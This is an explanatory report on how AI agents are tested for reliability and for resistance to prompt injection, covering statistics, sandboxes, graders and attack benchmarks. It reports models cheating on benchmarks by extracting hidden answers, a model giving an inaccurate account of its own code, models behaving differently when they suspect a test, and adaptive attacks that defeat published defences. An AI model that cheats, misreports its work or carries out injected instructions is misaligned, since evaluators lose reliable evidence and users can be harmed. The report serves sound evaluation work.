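$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. If nine of ten runs succeed, 9 of the 45 groups of eight exclude the failed run, so the estimate is 20%. If all ten succeed, the estimate is 100%. Over many such experiments with $p = 0.9$, the estimates average 43%, but ten runs of one task are too few for a dependable estimate. The corresponding estimate for pass@k is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

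When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was below 25% on the retail tasks. Current models do far better, but they are also less likely to succeed on all eight attempts than on one, because each attempt is another chance to fail.

Rare harm takes even more runs to rule out. If an assistant did something harmful in 1% of runs, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing 299 harmless runs in a row. A few dozen harmless runs therefore can't rule out a rate of harm that would be unacceptable in a system that pays a firm's bills every day.

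### When runs are not independent

An average success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it never completes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, now an old model, attempted tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

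If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%, but repeating the tasks would give very different results from repeatedly tossing a coin.

| Measure | If every task had a 50% chance | With the three groups of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in eight runs | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Eight successes in eight runs | 0.4% | 33.5% |

Applying the simple formula to the average would understate how consistent the agent is and overstate how much retries help. The firm needs to know which group its own tasks fall into. If the assistant cannot read the caterer's invoices, it will get them wrong every month, even if its average is high.

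Failures can also share a cause. If the bank changes its payment form, every later run may fail until someone updates the tool. A false note in the assistant's memory can cause errors in every payment to one supplier. Testers would miss this second problem if they reset everything between runs, so some tests should simulate several months in sequence and let the assistant keep its notes.

### What a time horizon measures

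METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. It first estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

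*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model is predicted to fail half its attempts, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that anyone can leave an agent alone with 27 hours of work.

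An agent is dependable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. If $\beta$ were 1, a value chosen here only to simplify the arithmetic, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% success on tasks of 6.75 hours and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons. Measuring 99% horizons would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

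A horizon also doesn't show what happened in the failed runs. A run counts as a failure whether the agent stops to ask a question or wipes a disk, so two models with the same horizon could pose very different risks to a firm that leaves them unattended.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's are about 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the gap.

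Testing an agent on the actual job avoids the extrapolation. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee. Epoch's work is not bookkeeping, but the firm could run the same kind of trial with last year's invoices.

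### Emulated tools, sandboxes and staged release

Testing on live systems is dangerous, and building copies of them takes work. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which avoided both problems by using a language model to simulate the tools. The tester wrote a description of a tool, such as a bank's payment tool, and when the agent called the tool, the model generated a plausible response. A second model then judged whether the agent had done something risky. ToolEmu covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases, and human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would also be failures in the real world.

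Emulation is still a quick way to look for problems before anyone has built the tools, but nothing keeps the emulated world consistent. The emulator might accept a payment and later report an unchanged balance, and there is no real account for a program to inspect.

A resettable sandbox runs working software with invented data. A simulated bank, for example, keeps track of the account balance during a run, and the tester can restore the starting state before the next one. This makes tests repeatable and lets a program check the results, but the results apply to the real system only as far as the sandbox matches it. If the simulated bank accepts every account number but the real one sometimes requires confirmation, the tests will not show how the agent handles that step.

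The sandbox must also keep the agent from affecting anything outside the test. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes UK AISI made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during the run, and a review of how it designs the tests. An office assistant is less dangerous, but its test copy should still have no working bank login and no way to reach real customers' inboxes.

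Staged release moves the test to the real firm while limiting the damage. For the first two months, the assistant could prepare payments while the office manager pays the bills as before, and the firm would compare the prepared payments with the actual ones. The assistant could then pay bills after approval, and later pay small bills from regular suppliers without approval. Real mail will contain cases that no tester imagined. But a small firm may process only thirty invoices a month, too few to detect a rare error, so staged release works better alongside sandbox testing than in place of it.

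### From a catalogue of risks to tests

Writing a sandbox test for each risk by hand is slow. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, introduced VERA to automate the work. It proceeds in four steps:

1. A language model reads about 800 research papers and builds three lists: 124 kinds of harm, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment. A new entry needs support from at least five papers or attack scenarios.
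2. A model combines one entry from each list into a concrete violation, such as exposing a project's credentials through a code-hosting task. After removing duplicates and impossible combinations, VERA had 39,078 candidates, from which it produced 1,600 test cases.
3. For each case, a model writes a script that sets up the starting state and a program, the verifier, that decides whether the violation occurred. Later runs replay both without changes.
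4. The agent works in a fresh sandbox with functioning email, code hosting, payment, messaging and search services. A second agent talks to it for up to ten turns and changes its approach according to the response.

The verifier uses the final state of the environment when that is enough to reach a verdict, and otherwise the log of tool calls. It uses the agent's reply only when the text itself is the harm, such as when it contains a password. Feng and colleagues chose this order because an agent may claim to have refused after making a harmful call, or claim to have complied without changing anything.

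Each case has three versions. The first contains only the legitimate task, the second adds an attacker who controls the user's messages, and the third also lets the attacker alter what some tools return. The figures for the first version are the percentages of runs in which the agent completed the task, and those for the other two are the percentages in which the violation occurred.

| Agent framework | Legitimate task completed | Violation, hostile user | Violation, hostile user and altered tool results |
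|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.1% | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Codex | 69.1% | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| OpenClaw | 58.0% | 82.8% | 89.1% |
| Hermes | 74.8% | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Average | 70.5% | 90.6% | 93.9% |

The high violation rates are a serious warning about agents whose users may be hostile. They apply less directly to the office manager, who isn't trying to steal from the firm. The rates also reflect harnesses combined with particular models. The models that Feng and colleagues name come from OpenAI, Google and three Chinese developers, so the Claude Code row is weak evidence about Anthropic's models.

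The two columns count different things, so the 20-point rise from the first to the second does not establish Feng and colleagues' claim that the attacker's ability to adapt caused it. An agent must get several steps right to complete a legitimate task, but a single harmful change is enough for a violation. Measuring how much adaptation helps the attacker would require running the same attacks with a fixed script.

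They also suggest that more capable agents are more vulnerable, since frameworks that complete more tasks also commit more violations. However, there are only four frameworks, and a run that crashes counts as neither a completion nor a violation, so an agent that crashes often may look safe. OpenClaw crashed more often, which would lower all its figures and could produce part of the pattern.

### Faulty graders

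A program that grades an agent by inspecting the final state gives the same result each time, but that result can be wrong every time. In 2025, Zhu, Jin and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which distinguishes two requirements. Completing the task should require the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the grader's result should match whether the agent completed the task. They found that benchmarks that violate these requirements can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

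τ-bench itself failed the check. In some of its airline tasks, the correct outcome is to change nothing, because the customer has asked for something the policy forbids. An agent that did nothing at all therefore left the right final state, and scored 38% on the airline tasks. A tester can catch this fault cheaply by running an agent that does nothing and another that acts at random before testing the real one. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

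Since then, models have become better at finding such faults on their own. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same simple harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR's time horizon estimate depended heavily on how it detected these attempts and whether it counted them as failures. Grader faults that barely affect one model's score may therefore greatly affect the next model's.

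A grader that relies on the model's own description of its work can also be misled. A researcher who posts as peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark designed to tempt models to cheat, and described the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model's explanations made the flagged runs look like false alarms, until closer inspection showed that the numbers in its code differed from those in its description. Asking a model about its actions afterwards may not settle whether it misbehaved. When UK AISI questioned GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview about suspicious actions in tests, each called its conduct acceptable in one quoted answer and unacceptable in another.

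Some results, such as whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful, have no final state that a program can check, so testers often use a language model as the judge. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) gave a model five to seven yes-or-no questions about each run, and people reviewed the runs with high risk scores. The judge agreed well with people on clear cases but less well on borderline ones. Reviewing only the high-scoring runs catches false alarms but misses dangerous runs that the judge scored low, so testers should also review a random sample of the rest.

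Training a dedicated judge helps mainly on cases similar to its training data. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on records from VERA, and it judged 93% of VERA test cases correctly. On R-Judge, a separate benchmark, its accuracy was 61.7%, the highest of the five classifiers they compared there. Another classifier caught every unsafe case but raised many false alarms, so its accuracy was 53.7%.

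### Models that suspect a test

Even with a perfect grader, a test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The 96% figure does not imply that the model faked its good conduct in any of those cases. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure that it is, and even a model that is sure may act as it would anywhere else. The figure also comes from alignment tests, and the rate might be lower for an assistant sorting ordinary invoices.

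A clean result proves less if the model suspected a test in most runs. The tester can compare those runs with the ones in which it did not, but if the model suspected a test about 96% of the time, only about 40 of 1,000 runs would be in the second group. Those runs might also differ in other ways, for instance by being easier. The tester would then have almost no direct evidence of how the model acts when it does not suspect a test.

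Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, it found signs that this suspicion had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because a builder can't adjust a safety score without knowing whether the effect raised or lowered it.

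An experiment can estimate how much a sign of being tested affects an agent's behaviour by changing only that sign. peralice added one sentence to a task that encourages shortcuts, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If the result holds up, good behaviour by the newer model in an obvious test is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

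A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, if it decides that nothing in the test is real and so nothing can be harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the test was simulated. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

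Builders can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work. The firm could replay last year's requests in a copy of its own systems, with believable names and untidy mail, and place the difficult cases among dozens of routine ones. It can also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its logs from staged release. If the assistant asks for approval in every test but in only half of the similar cases at work, the tests do not reliably predict its behaviour at work.

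### Testing again after a change

Test results apply to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that the tester used. Regression testing means rerunning a saved set of cases after a change to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. The set should include every failure the firm has had, such as the double rent payment.

| Change | What it can affect | What to test again |
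|---|---|---|
| Model | Every choice the assistant makes, including how it reacts to a suspected test | The whole set, with repeated runs |
| Standing instructions | Any choice, including in tasks the new wording does not mention | The whole set, with extra runs of tasks where the new wording could conflict with a rule |
| Tool or tool description | Tasks that use the tool, and the choice between it and other tools | Those tasks, tasks that use similar tools, and the match between the simulated tool and the real one |
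| Permission or policy | The worst effect the assistant can have, and what it does after a block | Any proofs about the policy, tasks that used to end in a refusal, and all checks for harmful changes |

Even small changes of wording deserve this much work. Vaid, for example, traced a sharp rise in cheating to one sentence in the agents' instructions. After a change of model, the rate at which the assistant pays the right bills has to be measured again, but a proof that every payment passes through the policy still holds because it depends only on the harness's code.

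Detecting a moderate decline in an agent's success rate takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs almost 700 independent runs of each version. Running both versions on the same cases can reduce this number. A firm that can do only fifty runs will notice a collapse in the success rate but may miss a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10%.

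Some changes come from outside the firm. A provider may replace a model without changing its name, or a supplier may rewrite a tool's description. To detect changes, the firm can store the model version, the instructions, a fingerprint of each tool description and the list of permissions with every test result. If any of these no longer matches, the firm's harness can return the assistant to preparing drafts until the tests have run again.

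## Measuring resistance to attack

The reliability tests in the previous section count failures that nobody is trying to cause. An attacker looks for inputs that make the agent fail and reuses whatever works, so an attack success rate depends on the attacker's skill, knowledge and number of tries as well as on the agent. A low rate may mean that the agent is robust or only that the attacks were weak.

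### The parts of an injection test

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which researchers tested CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, places its office, travel, messaging and banking tasks in four simulated environments. In each test case, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains, an agent works on a legitimate task and comes across text that tries to make it do something else. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a US government body that tests AI models. A similar case for the office assistant would consist of:

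- an environment, such as a simulated mailbox, ledger and bank, with tools the assistant can call;
- a user task, such as "pay this month's invoices";
- an injected task, such as forwarding confidential mail to an outside address, which the tester plants in an email the assistant will read;
- a check for each task, to determine whether the assistant completed it.

The tester needs both checks because an assistant can pay the invoices and forward the mail in the same run, and the office manager might notice only the payments.

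Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both kinds of result for the company's first model, Beam, and ten other models on an adapted version of AgentDojo. In each of 949 attacked runs per model, a tool result contained a message that posed as the user and asked the agent to complete the attacker's task first. Only the task varied between messages, which otherwise followed a fixed template. The last column shows the effect of adding a short instruction to treat tool results as data and take directions only from the user.

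| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 60.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Beam | 87.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.6% | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.3% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 83.5% | 43.4% | 1.1% |

Nemotron 3 Ultra appears more robust than Beam, but it also completed far fewer tasks when nobody attacked it, so its low attack success rate is partly due to its not acting. For Inkling 1T, a few lines of instructions seem to have nearly solved the problem. Reflection AI cautions that these figures measure resistance to one fixed message, not to an attacker who adapts the message to the model or to the instructions.

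### Attackers who adapt

In January 2025, CAISI published an experiment showing that attacks tailored to a model can succeed far more often than standard ones. AgentDojo's strongest standard attack succeeded in 11% of cases against an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models. CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks for that model on some of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best one succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for. The agent was the same in both tests, so the 11% mainly reflected the weakness of the standard attacks. The model is long out of date, so neither figure applies to current products.

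Defences have the same problem. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four classes of attack:

- gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording help the attack;
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures;
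- search, in which a model repeatedly varies the most successful attempts so far;
- human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

The table gives the highest rate that Nasr and colleagues report for an automated attack on each defence.

| Approach | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Added text marks which content to trust, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
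| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign, 96%; Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tested |
| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, over 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden test reveals whether outside text has taken control | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, every case tested |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, a technique that had helped in Amazon's study of task tampering. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of attempts against prompting defences. But an attacker who searched for wording that got past Prompt Sandwiching succeeded more than 95% of the time. These attacks often presented the malicious task as a step that the user's own task required, so emphasising the user's task did not help.

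The MELON defence runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. Tool calls that appear in both runs probably came from the outside text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked and could write text that made the agent behave differently in the two runs.

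These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, so their results are only indirect evidence about injection. The attackers also had a lot of computing power, and those attacking the filters saw the filter's confidence score after each try, which a stranger emailing the firm would not. Nasr and colleagues justify these conditions by the usual standard in computer security, that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

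None of the twelve defences limits the agent's actions as CaMeL does. The results are therefore evidence against claims that a model or filter can detect attacks, but not against restricting what a deceived model can do.

Some developers now test their models with automated attackers before release. Reflection AI hired Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, to attack Beam with a program called Shade, which made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. The injection tests covered 85 scenarios. Individual attempts rarely worked, but with repeated attempts Shade could find a successful attack in most scenarios. This result is much less reassuring than the 3.1% for the fixed message, even though Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models rather than Beam.

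### A public competition

Human attackers remain important because they find attacks that automated methods miss. Nasr and colleagues compared a search program with human participants on a set of cases that both attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of the cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger contest, which Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. In about 272,000 attempts, 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tool use. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates leave out the four scenarios used in an opening round.

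The participants had advantages over a real attacker. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could watch the model's response and try again. A stranger who emails the firm does not know what the office manager has asked the assistant or which tools it has.

Other rules made it harder for attackers to succeed. An attacker controlled only one piece of outside text and could not continue the attack over several turns. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final reply, although a stolen mailbox harms the firm even if the agent mentions the theft. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its success rate was 8.5% because only about half of those cases also met the conditions for the reply.

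A skilled attacker could succeed more often than the rates Dziemian and colleagues report, because those rates average experts with beginners, and experiments with finished attacks. They call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to attacks in a single turn, which is too strong, even though their attackers knew more than real ones would. The share of scenarios with at least one success, 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, better shows what the whole group could achieve.

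The organisers also took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it on another, and it is more likely to work if the first model was hard to beat. One group of nearly identical messages worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A model's score on a test of scientific knowledge did not reliably predict how well it resisted attack.

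### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives attack success rates both by attempt and by scenario. Newer Claude models have come out since, but the card is a good example of how to read such figures.

In one test, professional testers attacked models in 129 web browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The figures below are for models that reasoned before acting, without the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products. The last column shows how many scenarios would have had at least one successful attack, calculated as if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

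| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if attempts were alike and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 (63%) | 126 (98%) |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 (55%) | 125 (97%) |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 (9%) | 40 (31%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 (7%) | 11 (9%) |

For Opus 4.8, the calculation is $1-(1-0.315)^{10} \approx 0.98$. The actual figure was 63% because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. If an attempt in scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the expected share of $N$ scenarios that fall within $k$ independent attempts is

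$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

For a given average chance of success, this share is largest when every scenario has the same $p_i$ and smaller when the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. Opus 4.8's two results would both occur if attacks worked half the time in 63% of scenarios and never in the rest. The real pattern is probably less tidy, but the successes must be concentrated to some extent.

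Readers need both counts, as the results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 show. Attackers succeeded about 48 times against Opus 5 and about 12 times against Sonnet 5, but the number of scenarios in which they succeeded at least once was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 is clearly safer against an attacker who gets one try, but the test shows little difference between the two models when the attacker can try ten times.

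With more attempts, the count of successful attempts and the count of scenarios with at least one success can diverge further. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, yet 13 scenarios, about a third, had at least one success. Either figure would be accurate in a summary, but they would leave very different impressions.

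CAISI's older experiment has the same pattern. Across five injected tasks, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, 25 straight failures would have been almost impossible, so some of the cases must have been far harder than others.

An average also treats all successful attacks as equally serious. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The firm would do better to look at the rates for payments and confidential mail separately, since a small chance of losing its bank balance may matter more than a large chance of sending a stray email.

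### Results for one kind of work do not carry over to another

Anthropic also used the Gray Swan benchmark, which consists of 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition that had 28 new scenarios. The organisers chose these attacks because they worked on several models. The benchmark's score is the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The table compares it with the other tests, again without safeguards. For the other tests, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded is in brackets.

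| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding attempts | Computer-use attempts | Browser attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

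Mythos 5 did well on the Gray Swan benchmark and in coding but was almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in the browser. Sonnet 5 scored worst of the four models on the benchmark but best in the browser. In these results, the benchmark score was a poor guide to choosing a model for web research. Anthropic explains elsewhere that browsing is especially exposed because every page, advertisement and script can carry instructions, and because the agent can take many actions that an attacker could exploit.

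The attackers also differ between tests. In the computer-use test, Shade refined its attacks directly on the test cases. For coding, it had refined them on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so the attacks were not adapted to Opus 5. The Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Developers receive the competition's data on attacks against their own models, so a model may do better in later rounds partly because its developer trained it on similar attacks.

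Comparisons between companies are even harder. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the best model from a developer other than Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. Anthropic ran these tests without safeguards on its own models, while the others may have had some, which if anything favours its competitors. There are few published results to check these figures against. According to VentureBeat, by spring 2026 Anthropic had published prompt injection results for four kinds of work, and OpenAI had published them for one, as a single score against known attacks. Google had published none for Gemini 3.

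Even one developer's results can be hard to compare over time. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a coding test. In the coding test above, attackers succeeded in 7% of attempts against the later Opus 4.8. The newer model may be weaker, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios could also explain the difference.

The harness also affects how often attacks succeed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, none from late 2026, on 40 long command-line tasks with 56 attacks. A language model judge found the agent compromised in 19.6% of attacked runs, averaged over the models. The researchers then repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex, with the same model and task, and only 102 (22%) worked again.

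Part of that drop would have happened without a new harness. An attack that succeeded once may have done so by chance, and Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model. To separate chance from the effect of the harness, Nguyen and colleagues would also have had to repeat the attacks in the original harness. Still, the result is a reason for a firm to test its own assistant instead of relying on an attack success rate for the model.

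INFUSE also shows how much a rate can depend on the scoring. The judge found Claude Sonnet 4.6 compromised in 3.2% of runs, the lowest rate. But many of its runs stopped early because they reached a spending limit, and a program that looked for concrete traces of attacks found them in 11.4%. The judge found GPT-5 compromised in 26.3% of attacked runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3%. A firm that checked only whether the task was completed would have missed most of the successful attacks.

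### What zero successes can establish

When Anthropic repeated the browser test with auto mode's probes and action classifier switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

As with tests for rare harm, a clean result only puts an upper limit on the rate. Suppose that attackers like these could succeed within ten attempts in a share $q$ of all similar scenarios. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the chance that none of them fell would be $(1-q)^{129}$. That chance drops to 5% when

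$$q = 1-0.05^{1/129} \approx 0.023,$$

so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with up to 2.3% of scenarios being vulnerable. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of scenarios.

Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, as the concentrated results for Opus 4.8 show. Ten failures in a well-protected scenario reveal little about a different one, so dividing by all 1,290 attempts to get a limit of 0.23% would be wrong.

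One attack attempt, in one scenario, succeeded against Opus 4.8 with auto mode. The corresponding upper limit is 3.6%, so the test cannot reliably distinguish one success from none. The improvement in the models themselves, from 81 vulnerable scenarios to 11, is far too large to be due to chance.

The 2.3% limit applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test. Anthropic curated the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of real use. They were stricter than real use in one respect, because Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent would always encounter the attack. But the attackers may have been easier to resist than determined ones. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but describes a set of prepared environments containing attacks, and does not say whether anyone refined those attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode on.

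Anthropic also describes the two parts of auto mode as failing independently. If each part missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both if their failures were independent, but as many as 10% could if the same attacks fooled both. Some independence is plausible because the classifier does not read the outside text. However, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when a defender combined several filters, and EchoLeak got past three different safeguards. A test in which no attack succeeds cannot show how often the two parts fail together.

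The firm could learn more by hiring attackers, describing its safeguards to them, and giving them several weeks with a copy of its assistant. If they found nothing, that would be better evidence than passing another hundred ready-made scenarios, but it still wouldn't be proof. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Nearly solved, or never fully solvable

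The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its optimistic headline on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, though the article explains that this result holds only with auto mode. It also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C reached a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection.

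There is good evidence that models are becoming more resistant to attack. Within two months, the attack success rate in browser use without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, and the rates for coding and computer use fell by more than 90%. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. An attack that takes hundreds of attempts also requires more resources and is easier to notice than one that works the first time.

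A small rate can still mean many successful attacks. A single attempt from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeds against Opus 5 about 0.2% of the time. If attackers made a million such attempts across all of a provider's customers, about 2,000 would succeed, whether or not the attempts were independent. The firm would receive only a few of those attempts and might never suffer a successful attack, but the provider could expect successful attacks almost every day.

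"Nearly solved" is therefore a fair description of how some products perform against the attacks in these tests. "Never fully solvable" is a claim about guarantees, and low measured attack success rates do not refute it. Low rates had also been reported for most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Even if the claim is true, attacks could still become uncommon, and a firm may still benefit from choosing a more robust model.

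The pessimistic view is the safer basis for deciding permissions. If the assistant could empty the firm's bank account, a possible failure in one scenario out of fifty is too risky without a payment policy in the harness. The same rate might be tolerable if the assistant could only draft replies for the office manager to send.

Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, so even if the true rate of successful attacks were zero, an assistant could still pay the stranger's false invoice.

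## What the model provider and the application builder can each control and check

The office assistant paid the stranger's false invoice because its model did not flag the new account number and its harness had no rule about account numbers. Only the model provider can retrain the model, and only the application builder can add a rule to the harness. Control is split this way in many commercial agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and reports that nearly all run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, although other companies build many of them.

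### Layer by layer

| Layer | Who can change it | Evidence they can produce | What the other party needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider | Test results for a named model version | Which version the provider tested, in what harness, and what still goes wrong |
| Model safeguards, such as probes | Provider, though a builder can add its own | Attack success rates with the safeguard on and off | Whether the safeguard runs on the builder's calls |
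| Harness | Builder | A proof or test that every payment passes the policy | Usually nothing, unless a failure seems to come from the model |
| Tools | Builder and tool suppliers | Tests of the tools in combination, and fingerprints of their descriptions | What kinds of action the agent can take, so that the provider can test similar ones |
| Credentials | Builder and deploying firm | A list of what each login permits and when it expires | Nothing for the provider, but the firm needs the whole list |
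| Instructions | Provider in its own products, builder elsewhere | Results with and without a given instruction | Which instructions were in the context during the provider's tests |
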